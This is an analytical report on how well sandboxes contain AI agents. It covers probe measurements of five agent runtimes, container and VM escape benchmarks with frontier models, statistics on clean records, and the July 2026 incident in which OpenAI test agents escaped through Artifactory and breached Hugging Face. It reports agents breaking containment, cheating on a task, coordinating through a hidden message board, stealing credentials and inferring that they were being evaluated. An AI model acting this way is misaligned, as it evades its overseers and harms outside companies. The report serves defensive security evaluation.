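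Google's rewards bring in reports that a developer who paid less would never receive, so the long list of repaired escapes in Chrome may partly reflect good practice. An agent runtime with no published escapes might be strong, or it might be too new or obscure for anyone to have tried to break it. Some flaws are known only to the people who exploit them, as the VMware flaws apparently were for a year. The absence of published escapes is therefore weak evidence of strength unless the developer can also say who has looked for them, for how long and for what reward.

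The histories are more useful for checking particular claims. One working escape refutes a claim that code cannot leave a given version in a given configuration, whatever the totals for other products. The histories can also show whether a developer fixes a whole class of mistakes or only the latest example. Sarai's check of every file write in runc was an attempt to fix a whole class, while vm2's successive fixes for nested sandboxes were closer to fixing one example at a time.

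## What measurements of current agent sandboxes show

Few people have tried to break the newer sandboxes, but anyone can measure them by running harmless test programs, called probes, inside them. The probes record what they can reach and what information about the host is exposed. Public records also show how old a sandbox's components are. In June 2026, two researchers published measurements of this kind for five products that run AI agents' code.

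Three of the five sandboxes use microVMs, each with a different virtual machine monitor (Firecracker for E2B, libkrun for Microsandbox and Cloud Hypervisor for Arrakis). The fourth, gVisor, uses a user-space kernel, and the fifth, Daytona, uses runc containers. The researchers tested all five on one physical server with default settings and took six measures. Three came mainly from probes of which kernel features sandboxed code can reach, what it can learn about the host, and which extra restrictions are on. The other three came from public records of vulnerabilities, how soon each product adopts fixes, and fuzzing (automated testing with generated inputs).

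The adversary model is actively hostile code that one organisation runs on its own machines without network access. It excludes attacks between customers who share a machine, side channels in the hardware, and tampering with the software supply chain. This puts Weissman and colleagues' attacks on Firecracker out of scope, so a company that hosts many customers would need other evidence. The researchers measured conditions that may make an escape easier or harder, but they did not attempt an escape or replay an old one.

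| Product | Isolation | Leaks about the host (28 probes) | Kernel features reached (of 14) | Extra restrictions on (of 7) | Adoption of fixes, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | microVM | 0 | 7 | 2 | Self-hosted: 399 days on one version, a doubtful figure; hosted: unknown |
| Microsandbox | microVM | 0 | 11 | 0 | Updates every one to three months |
| Arrakis | microVM | 1 | 12 | 1 | At least 471 days on one version |
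| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 5 | 4 | No delay |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 | 1 | Up to date |

Only the leaks follow the order expected from the mechanisms. The container row describes only one product, which runs its containers in privileged mode, so a container with Docker's normal restrictions would probably have exposed fewer of the 14 features.

### Whose kernel the probe reached

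The 14 features are parts of Linux that attackers have exploited before or that give them more to attack, such as the fast input-output system io_uring and the device file for creating virtual machines. Arrakis, a microVM, exposed 12 of them, and Daytona, a privileged container, exposed 11, so the microVM seems weaker.

However, the two numbers refer to different kernels. In Daytona, the features belong to the host's kernel. In Arrakis, Microsandbox and E2B, they belong to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits one of the guest kernel's features is still inside the virtual machine. The column is therefore not evidence that Arrakis is easier to escape than Daytona. In gVisor, the features belong to the Sentry.

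One of Arrakis's 12 features does affect the host. Code in the sandbox can open the device for creating virtual machines. The researchers used three read-only queries to confirm that the device worked, but did not create a virtual machine. A virtual machine inside another one relies on the host's hypervisor, so this default gives an attacker more host code to probe for flaws. The researchers could not tell whether Arrakis's developers had intended this default.

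The study is not entirely clear about what it counted. The researchers say Arrakis would have scored 14 if they had examined only the monitor's main thread, but scored 12 because the other threads have a system-call filter. That filter restricts the monitor on the host and cannot stop a program in the guest from calling the guest's kernel. If the filter did lower the score, the count mixes the host's kernel with the guest's.

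The system call filters are a better measure of exposure to the host. Firecracker's filter allows 55 system calls and gVisor's allows 84, while the researchers found no filter on the host side of Microsandbox or Daytona. Agache and colleagues reported 24 for Firecracker in 2020, so the number has apparently more than doubled, though the two counts may use different methods.

METR warns evaluators about a similar mistake with gVisor, which "can look less isolated if you measure it naively". Inside gVisor, a program can create a user namespace (a separate set of user identities) and write to a file that triggers emergency commands on ordinary Linux. It also sees a status line showing that no system-call filter is on. An ordinary container on METR's platform restricts these interfaces, so gVisor would score lower on a simple checklist.

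But all three are part of gVisor's imitation of Linux. A command written to the emergency file never reaches the host, and the filter applies to gVisor's own process, where the sandboxed program cannot see it. METR tells people who score escape tests to judge "whether the host was reached, not whether a dangerous-looking interface is visible". The same advice applies to the count of 14 features.

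Edera's *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* describes a comparable measurement with 40 probes. Edera treats a feature as closed only if the kernel refuses permission. It counts the feature as reachable if the kernel gives any other response, even an invalid-argument error, because the kernel has to run some of its code to produce that response. This is a sensible rule for Sysbox, a container runtime whose containers share the host's kernel, but it would have the same problem as the count for Arrakis if applied to a microVM. Edera sells a competing runtime. The percentage also presumably gives every feature equal weight, although some are much more dangerous than others.

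Copy Fail, a 2026 vulnerability in the Linux kernel's interface to its encryption code, shows why it matters which kernel a program reaches. It let an ordinary user become root on nearly every Linux system shipped since 2017. On a shared kernel, an attacker in one container could also affect other customers' containers. E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* states that the company's sandboxes are unaffected "by design". The June study is more precise about microVMs in general, stating that such a flaw affects them only through the guest's kernel. An agent might therefore become root in its own sandbox without gaining anything on the host, so a developer who says "not affected" should specify whether that means the sandbox or the host.

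### What the sandbox reveals about the host

The researchers classed a result as a leak when a probe returned the host's own information instead of a value made for the sandbox. Daytona's containers leaked details including the host's processor model, amount of memory, kernel version, microcode version and disk serial numbers. Although these leaks are not escapes, the kernel and microcode versions help an attacker work out which known flaws the host still has, and a disk's serial number lets the attacker recognize the same machine on a later visit.

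gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name in its firmware, which on a cloud machine often identifies the provider. Arrakis revealed only the processor model, because of a default that the operator can change. The researchers warn against concluding that Arrakis is more isolated than gVisor because it leaked one item fewer. The difference comes from one setting in Arrakis and two files that gVisor's developers have not yet imitated.

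A count of zero leaks can also include inconclusive probes. For E2B, 25 of the 28 probes returned values made for the sandbox, two found nothing to read, and one was inconclusive. The inconclusive probe checked whether a system-call filter was on. The test program on the host had no filter either, so a matching answer could not show whether the sandbox had leaked anything. The researchers count an inconclusive probe as neither a pass nor a leak, and they also label a check inconclusive if it gives different answers in two runs within an hour. They give E2B and Microsandbox an overall "pass" on leakage, which means only that no probe found a leak.

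Daytona's total partly depends on timing. In an earlier run, a leftover virtual disk made the host's list of disk partitions differ from the container's. The probe therefore recorded no leak of that list, although Daytona's isolation had not changed.

### Extra restrictions

The seven restrictions include system-call filters, limits on root's powers and a cap on the number of processes. The researchers could not test one of them, SELinux, because their server used a rival system, AppArmor. They decline to rank products by how many restrictions are on, because these restrictions provide most of the isolation in a container but serve as a second barrier in a microVM, in case an attacker takes over the monitor.

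gVisor is harder to place. The researchers describe its four restrictions as the means by which it isolates code, whereas gVisor's developers say they use such kernel features "for defense-in-depth rather than as a primary layer of defense", since the Sentry comes first. The developers' description fits the design better, because an attacker meets the filter only after breaking into the Sentry. On either view, gVisor's four and Microsandbox's zero do not show that gVisor has the stronger main boundary. They do show that an attacker who took over Microsandbox's monitor would find few further obstacles on the host by default.

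The researchers prefer to count the restrictions that an operator cannot add without changing the product's source code. They found none for the three microVM products, one for gVisor and five for Daytona. Four of Daytona's five result from its developers' decision to use privileged mode, so another product built on runc could avoid them. The researchers mostly inferred from the source code that an operator could add the other restrictions, and did not check whether the sandbox would still work afterwards.

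### Published flaws and missing fixes

In the two years to 20 May 2026, the researchers found eleven published vulnerabilities in isolation software: four in runc, three in gVisor, two each in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and none in libkrun. The Linux kernel had about 3,500. With numbers this small, the choice of dates matters. The count excludes the January 2024 runc escape vulnerability, which came a few months before the period began.

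The researchers count both Firecracker flaws as escapes, and say these were its first on public record. One was a memory error in a virtual device, which a guest might be able to use to attack the monitor, though nobody had published a working escape. The other was in the jailer, a companion program that further restricts Firecracker. According to *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, the attacker already had to be a user on the host with permission to write to the jailer's folders. Code inside a microVM does not have that access, so the jailer flaw was not an escape from the sandbox. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) adds that Amazon's own services were not exposed, because they restrict access to those folders.

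A published fix helps users only when their product adopts it, and the five products differed greatly in adopting fixes. Arrakis had stayed on version 44.0 of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, while its developers published twelve newer releases. That version was 471 days old, but its age overstates how long users went without an available security fix. Arrakis had missed two serious security fixes. One had been available for 90 days, and the other, for a flaw that could let a guest take over the host, had been available for seven.

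The figure of 399 days for self-hosted E2B is probably wrong. The researchers say that E2B adopted a build of Firecracker 1.14.1 on 17 April 2025. But in January 2026 AWS named 1.14.1 as the fix for the jailer flaw, which 1.14.0 still had. NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.0* also lists a fix for a bug that appears from Linux 6.17, which came out only in September 2025. Either the date or the version number must be wrong. If the researchers meant April 2026, E2B had used the build for 34 days.

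Firecracker's developers fixed the memory error in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 on 7 April 2026, 44 days before the researchers' check. If E2B's default build was 1.14.1 and nobody had added the fix separately, it was still missing the fix when the researchers checked. They could not see which version E2B's hosted service ran, and they mark an unknown version as a failure on this measure because a customer cannot check it.

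They also corrected an earlier finding about Daytona. They had assumed that its users got runc from Ubuntu, which had declined to add the fixes for the 2025 escapes to its standard package in one release. But Daytona's instructions tell users to install Docker, which includes its own copy of runc with the fixes. Daytona, which did worst on leaks, was therefore up to date, at least for users who followed the instructions.

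gVisor's developers repair flaws first and announce them later. For the four most recent, the fix was in a release between 165 and 458 days before the vulnerability became public. Users who kept up with releases were protected before they knew about the problem, but anyone who waited for an announcement before updating would have been exposed throughout.

### Where nobody has looked

The researchers exclude libkrun from their ranking by published flaws. It has none on record, but they think the most likely reason is that nobody has searched, since they found no public fuzzing or academic study of it. They therefore describe the number of flaws remaining in libkrun as unmeasured.

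Fuzzing is one sign of how thoroughly people have searched the other projects for bugs. Of the five, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with results that outsiders can follow. runc has two small fuzzing programs that cover little of its code. A search of Firecracker's public repository found no fuzzer, although Amazon may well run one privately.

Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks only confirm that they compile, so their existence provides little evidence of containment strength. One of them targets the virtual disk, where someone from the Qubes OS project, auditing the code by hand, found the serious flaw that Arrakis missed. Running the fuzzer regularly might have exposed the flaw earlier. A developer who cites fuzzing to support a containment claim should therefore say how long the fuzzer has run and on which code.

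The researchers could trace the history of five repairs, and none was credited to a fuzzer. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, particularly for gVisor, because its developers may fix the bugs the fuzzer finds without publishing a vulnerability.

### Why there is no overall score

The measures disagree because they depend on different people's decisions. Daytona's developers chose privileged mode, while Docker keeps its runc current. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published fixes promptly, but Arrakis's developers didn't adopt them. Averaging the measures would hide these differences, and the weights would depend on what each user fears. An old default version could be decisive for someone who installs the product and leaves it alone, but someone who rebuilds the sandbox from source every week can ignore it.

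The researchers ask four questions of each product: how well it resists escape, how little it reveals, whether operators can add restrictions, and whether fixes arrive. No product gets an unqualified yes to all four. Only gVisor gets one on escape, while Daytona fails every question except the last. A product fails on escape if it has at least three escapes in two years and leaves the host's kernel unfiltered. This test relies partly on counting published flaws, which favours projects that few people examine. The researchers also come close to ranking the products when they call gVisor the strongest on five of the six measures, which is hard to reconcile with its two leaks.

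The study's test programs are public, so others can repeat the probes. No independent replication or detailed reply from the vendors seems to have appeared yet. A replication with several container products would be especially useful, since the study compares kinds of isolation using only one container product and one user-space kernel.

The researchers plan a second part on how the products are configured, including egress control and credential handling. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) reports a test in which data left a Kata microVM over the network, while a policy-enforcing proxy blocked the same request. None of the June study's six measures would have distinguished the two set-ups.

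## What escape tests with AI agents show

The June study's probes recorded what sandboxed code could reach but did not attack anything. In an escape test, testers put an AI agent in a sandbox, tell it to get out, and see whether it does. Several organisations published such tests in 2026. Some mainly measure how good the agent is at attacking, while others measure how strong the sandbox is, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

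### Eighteen planted weaknesses

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent has to break out of a container. The researchers, from Oxford University and UK AISI, planted a known weakness in each task. Four weaknesses are in Kubernetes, the software that manages large numbers of containers, or in its permissions. Eight are in a container's settings or runtime, and six involve the kernel. The easiest include an exposed Docker socket and privileged mode. Two others are the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024.

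UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* runs each container inside a virtual machine that it describes as hardened, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. An agent succeeds if it submits the flag, a short text stored in a file on the virtual machine but outside the container. The agent knows that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness is present. It has a command line and usually root privileges, but no search tool, and nobody monitors it. Each model gets five runs at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run.

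A security expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, from under ten minutes to an hour or two. In the first results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2, in 40% of runs at level 3, and in none at levels 4 and 5.

The 40% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 14 of its 15 runs on three of the seven level 3 tasks and in none of its runs on the other four. GPT-5's pattern was almost the same. If a container has one of these weaknesses, such an agent will therefore get out either nearly always or rarely, depending on the weakness.

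None of the 18 containers was both correctly configured and up to date, so the benchmark cannot show whether such a container would prevent an escape. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* quotes the researchers as concluding that "correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes remain appropriate isolation for current models". In their updated paper, Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor at minimum. The newer advice is more cautious and probably better, given how often people have found new flaws in runc, but neither statement follows from the test.

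### The update and three scores for one model

Soon after releasing the benchmark, the researchers tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per run, forty times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. The table gives the scores from the update, including slightly recalculated scores for the two older models.

| Model | Tokens per run | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs | Tasks solved at least once |
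|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |

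Marchand and colleagues give three overall figures for Opus 4.5: 49%, 52% and 56%. The first fits 44 successes in 90 runs. The second fits 44 successes in 84 runs, probably because the update leaves out some runs interrupted by errors. The success totals match only by coincidence, since the update has two fewer successes at level 2 and two new ones at level 5. The researchers don't explain the level 5 successes, and the main text still reports none at that level.

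The 56% is described as the share of runs that succeeded, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 of 18. It is compared with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is also a share of tasks. Measured by runs, success rose from 52% to 84%. Both comparisons show a large gain in under five months, but part of it may come from the bigger budget.

The human difficulty grades were also a poor guide to which tasks were hard for the agents. Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, though level 4 has only two tasks. When two more experts graded the 18 tasks independently, pairs of experts agreed exactly on only 9 to 11 of them, though they never differed by more than two levels. A developer who says that a sandbox resists "attacks up to level 4" would be rating it by how hard the attacks are for people.

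### Why runs failed

A failed run does not always mean that the container resisted the agent. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent broke its own environment while trying an attack and could no longer run commands. For the other newer models, this happened in 47% to 65% of failed runs. Sometimes the whole virtual machine stopped responding.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is a fair rule for measuring escapes, but a crash would also stop every other program on a shared machine, and testers who report only escapes would miss this damage.

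Some agents gave up before using their budget. GPT-5.2 did so in 92% of its failed runs, and it scored 27% overall, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-5. In nearly half of all its runs it wrote something that looked like a refusal, often a request for authorisation. The researchers suspect a change in training but cannot confirm it. A developer who tested a sandbox with GPT-5.2 alone would have got a result that overstated the sandbox's strength, because an attacker could use a model that doesn't refuse, or find a way round the refusals.

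During development, other agents reached the flag by four routes the researchers had not planned. Two used default login credentials on the virtual machine, and the other two used a different known flaw in an old kernel. The researchers closed these routes and checked later successes for new ones. The test was intended for one boundary but exposed mistakes at another, even though its designers were specialists in sandboxing.

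Telling the agent which weakness was present roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Agents with web search could often find such information themselves, so the benchmark may understate what they would do in ordinary use. It may also overstate this, because nobody was watching the agents or trying to stop them, as a well-run company might.

### One researcher's virtual machine

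In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) counts three escapes by an AI agent from a virtual machine, which should be a harder target than a container. The test was for the security company Trail of Bits, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The agent ran in an ordinary QEMU virtual machine on Dinaburg's own Linux computer and had to read a flag file on the host. It first escaped with the computer's existing software in place, and Dinaburg updated the software after each of the first two escapes.

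| Attempt | State of the host | Class of weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Missing a recent kernel fix | A publicly known flaw in the host's kernel | The host froze after about an hour |
| Second | Latest kernel offered by Debian 12, an older release of Linux | Two flaws in a networking library, fixed by its developers but not in Debian's package | Escape |
| Third | QEMU and the library rebuilt from the newest source, with only the features Dinaburg needed | Three zero-days and one kernel flaw fixed elsewhere but not in Debian | A reliable escape |

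A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds or uses it. The third attempt took about 12 hours, during which the agent abandoned several approaches that didn't work. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when it froze.

The first result was a crash. Dinaburg has "no doubt" that the agent would have made the attack work with more revision. That may well be right, since the agent had built the attack without a public example to copy. But it had not reached the flag, so the run would count as a failure under SandboxEscapeBench's rules. The test therefore demonstrated two escapes and gave strong warning of a possible third.

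Dinaburg also started the agent on the host, with a connection into the virtual machine, because attacks might crash the virtual machine and stop an agent inside it. Dinaburg accepted that the agent might cheat because people could check any finished attack. An agent on the host can also find out which versions and settings the host uses, which an agent confined to the virtual machine would have to infer. The result is best read as evidence about code that an attacker prepares outside the virtual machine and then runs inside it.

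The computer was also less secure than a careful operator's would be. Dinaburg had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws such as Spectre. The agent noticed and tried to use those flaws to read the host's memory, but the method was too unreliable. It does not appear in the final chain of flaws, so the missing protections do not explain the third escape. The missing kernel fix might partly explain it, because a fully current kernel would probably have broken that chain. It is unknown whether the agent would then have found a replacement.

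Despite these reservations, the third result refutes the claim that an up-to-date, cut-down build of QEMU is enough to stop any AI agent. Three of the four flaws had no fix that Dinaburg could have installed. The agent found them in less time than most developers need to release an update, even though people have examined the software for years. Dinaburg had already removed unneeded features, which is the usual advice for making a virtual machine safer.

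One success on one computer does not show how often such an attack would work, and the result does not transfer directly to other designs. In the post's conclusion, quoted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), Dinaburg limits the claim to "an off-the-shelf VM" and blames the amount of code that an attacker can reach. Schneier introduces the quotation more bluntly, saying that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work".

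Dinaburg's narrower wording is easier to defend. The design argument still favours Firecracker over QEMU, although both depend on the host's kernel. According to the summary of InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), Firecracker "provided some containment", which is too vague to support a claim. Edera, whose product uses virtual machines, responded with a post titled *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*. Edera has an obvious interest in distinguishing its product from QEMU, but the title summarises the design argument reasonably well.

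### What a sandboxed agent learned about its operators

An agent can obtain valuable information without crossing the boundary with the host. In April 2026, UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reported a test with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The institute ran the agent in a sandbox on its research platform and asked it to find out how and why someone had deployed it. At first the agent had no outside network access except through internal proxies to language models.

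| What the agent learned | Where it found the information |
|---|---|
| The institute's name | Domain names in network settings and security certificates |
| An employee's full name | A username in the container's DNS settings |
| The cloud provider and type of hardware | Hardware identifiers and version strings |
| How the platform routes and authenticates requests to models | The agent's own configuration files |
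| A timeline of the institute's research | More than a thousand names of customised models, returned by one request |

The staff tried to close the leaks after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. For example, when they added a proxy to hide the institute's addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting directly to outside services and identified the institute from their certificates.

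None of this is an escape by the usual definition, unless the containment claim covers the operators' identity. The information could still help an attacker, and an agent that contacts outside services might pass it on. The agent also worked out that it was in an evaluation. This affects the evidence from other tests, because an agent that knows it is being evaluated may behave differently or deliberately do badly. UK AISI points out that removing every identifying detail may not help, since an unusually empty environment is itself a clue.

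The June study's 28 probes for leaks would have caught some of this, such as the hardware identifiers. But fixed probes can only detect the kinds of leak they were written to test for. They would probably not have covered a list of model names available through a permitted connection, which gave the most revealing information in UK AISI's test. *SandboxBench*, another public test, scores three kinds of failure separately, with eight challenges on escape, three on sending data past network filters and four on finding planted credentials. Separate scores support a containment claim better than a single score, since a sandbox can do well on one kind of failure and badly on another.

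### Sandboxes that held

Published tests in which a well-configured sandbox withstood a capable agent are much rarer than reports of escapes. SandboxEscapeBench ran its containers inside virtual machines, but it did not test whether those machines could withstand an agent. The task ended when an agent reached the flag in the virtual machine, and Marchand and colleagues put hypervisor escapes out of scope.

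The clearest case comes from Edera, which tested its own product. The product gives each workload a virtual machine with its own kernel, on a hypervisor based on Xen. Edera reports that it blocked 16 of the 18 SandboxEscapeBench tasks and mitigated one. Edera ran 14 of the tasks on a live system and assessed the other four on paper, because they need a kernel version or runtime that the product doesn't contain. In the remaining case, the operator had shared the host's files with the workload, and code in the sandbox could read the host's password file and change its scheduled jobs. Edera treats this as the operator's mistake, much as gVisor's developers do with the Docker socket. Its headline of "zero escapes" is therefore true only if such mistakes are excluded.

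These results are weaker evidence than they look. Marchand and colleagues chose weaknesses that let code out of a container with a shared kernel, so most of the attacks have no target in Edera's design. It is useful for a buyer to know that old flaws in runc do not affect a product without runc, but this reveals little about flaws in the product's own code. Edera also writes that AI models "escaped Docker 18 times", but 18 is the number of weaknesses, and neither model in the first results could exploit them all. Edera then compares an escape rate of about 50% with zero for its own product, although the first figure is the agents' success rate and the second comes from Edera's own check of each scenario.

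Edera's second test is more relevant. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access inside one of its virtual machines, provided documentation of the architecture, answered the agent's questions, and told it to read a flag on the host. The agent examined the hypervisor's interfaces for days and did not get out. This is real evidence in the product's favour, since the agent attacked the boundary that matters and had more help than most attackers would. However, the vendor ran the test itself and describes only one attempt. Edera also concludes that the isolation held because the boundary is a hypervisor, which is too general, since Dinaburg's agent got out of a virtual machine. Elsewhere in the post, Edera correctly adds that such a boundary holds only until someone finds a zero-day in the hypervisor.

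### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of escaping in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no escapes in n runs is then (1 − p) to the power n. If p is large, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Five failures in a row therefore don't rule out an agent that escapes in nearly half of its runs. Marchand and colleagues give 43% for the same case because they use a slightly different method. For larger numbers of runs, 3/n is a good approximation, where n is the number of runs.

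The bound applies to a single run, but people who deploy agents run them many times. If the chance of escape is 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one escape over 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each upper bound.

| Runs without an escape | 95% upper bound per run | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 further runs, at that bound |
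|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Practically certain |
| 5 | 45% | Practically certain |
| 30 | 9.5% | Practically certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, and it is zero if the sandbox has no flaw that the agent can find. The table shows the risks that the test has not ruled out. A developer who has seen no escapes in 300 runs can fairly say that the rate is probably under 1% for runs like those, but not that a customer with 1,000 runs is safe. Ruling out an escape risk above 5% over 1,000 runs would take about 58,400 clean runs, which few developers could afford if each run used a strong model and a large budget.

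Edera's long test with Opus 4.6 counts as a single run in this calculation, so the upper bound is 95%. This undervalues the test a little, because the agent tried many routes over several days. But the attempts were not independent, since they all came from one agent with one set of ideas, and there is no good way to convert days of effort into a number of trials.

The runs also aren't independent if the agent's tools are broken or the model refuses the task. All 300 runs will then fail for the same reason, and the sandbox will look secure whether or not it is. A sensible check is to run the same agent, with the same instructions and budget, against a copy of the sandbox with a known weakness planted in it. If the agent never escapes from that copy either, its failure to escape the real sandbox is very weak evidence of containment. SandboxEscapeBench supplies suitable weaknesses for containers,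 and worked solutions have confirmed that all its tasks can be solved.

### A bound for one attacker

The calculation treats p as a fixed number, but p is specific to one model attacking one version of a sandbox with one budget. If any of these changes, the old runs no longer bound the new rate, because they sampled a different population. This is easy to forget when the sandbox itself has not changed.

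In the first SandboxEscapeBench results, none of the nine models escaped through the 2024 runc flaw. GPT-5 failed in all five of its runs, which gives an upper bound of 45% on its success rate. In the update, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Mythos Preview each succeeded in all five runs on the same task with the same flaw. The earlier bound was correct for GPT-5 with 2.5 million tokens, but it did not apply to the newer models. Even 3,000 failures by GPT-5 would not have ruled out their success, because a model that doesn't know how to use a weakness can fail any number of times.

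A larger token budget has a similar effect on a single model. Marchand and colleagues found that average success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount. They warn that success on individual weaknesses may not follow this curve, and that a weakness should not be ruled out because agents never exploited it at 100,000 tokens. On the harder tasks, the curve flattened in long runs largely because the agents crashed their sandboxes, so this may not be a real limit.

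Edera's clean result is for Opus 4.6, which escaped in 66% of its benchmark runs, compared with 84% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. Determining whether Edera's product would contain them would require new runs.

A developer citing a clean record should therefore name the model, the budget per run, the number of runs, the sandbox's version and the date. Any grade based on that record needs an expiry date. An invented example is: "In November 2026, model X failed to read a file on the host in 300 runs of 100 million tokens each, against release 3.1 with default settings. It succeeded in 280 of 300 runs against a copy with a planted flaw." A reader can work out the 1% bound from this and see when a newer model has made it obsolete.

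## What happened when AI labs' test environments failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a task and, unlike agents in escape tests, had not been told to get out. Other organisations then searched their own records, and several found that agents had attacked real companies during tests.

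"Escape" describes only some of these cases. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary, but in tests run by the company Irregular, somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, and UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose.

### The boundary OpenAI intended

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that each run had its own container, with separate controls on its network access. Some workloads had a limited browser, while others were meant to have no internet access.

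Agents often need to install software packages, which usually come from public websites. To keep the containers from contacting those sites, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. The agents had no internet connection of their own, but they could send requests to Artifactory, which had one so that it could download packages and pass them on.

Artifactory also let the agents communicate with each other. OpenAI meant to keep agents in different runs apart, but many of them used the same Artifactory with the same login. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to separate its users' activity. An agent could leave messages in Artifactory with only the permissions it needed to install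 packages. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 used one Artifactory message board between 8 and 13 July.

METR's investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its technical report, which they had not seen. The account of how the boundary failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate the key findings, and Hugging Face's records support the link between its incident and OpenAI's.

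### Warnings from May to early July

Agents had been crossing both boundaries for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The table gives the main events from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in Artifactory, asking other agents for a missing file | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
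| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory through a previously unknown flaw | An alert on 27 June led responders to the ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| 4 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | From 5 July, responders found the compromise, rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the flaw they had found |
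| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No detection until 19 July |

The rebuilt environment contained the agents for about a day of use. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The rebuild had blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But the agents could still reach Artifactory, which was still connected to the internet, so they needed only one more flaw to get out.

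A team had seen the message board in late May, and on 27 June responders traced an alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. The people who decided to restart the tests apparently had not learned of these findings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

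### From the break-in to the disclosure

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got out through Artifactory, a shared service. Blocking direct connections was of little use while that route was open.

The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that had leaked online and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such logins, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. The agents gained full control of at least one production machine, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

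Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had powered the agents. They traced the activity to "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", many of which were presumably OpenAI's test containers.

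OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory. This was part of a separate attack, on OpenAI's own infrastructure, that had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

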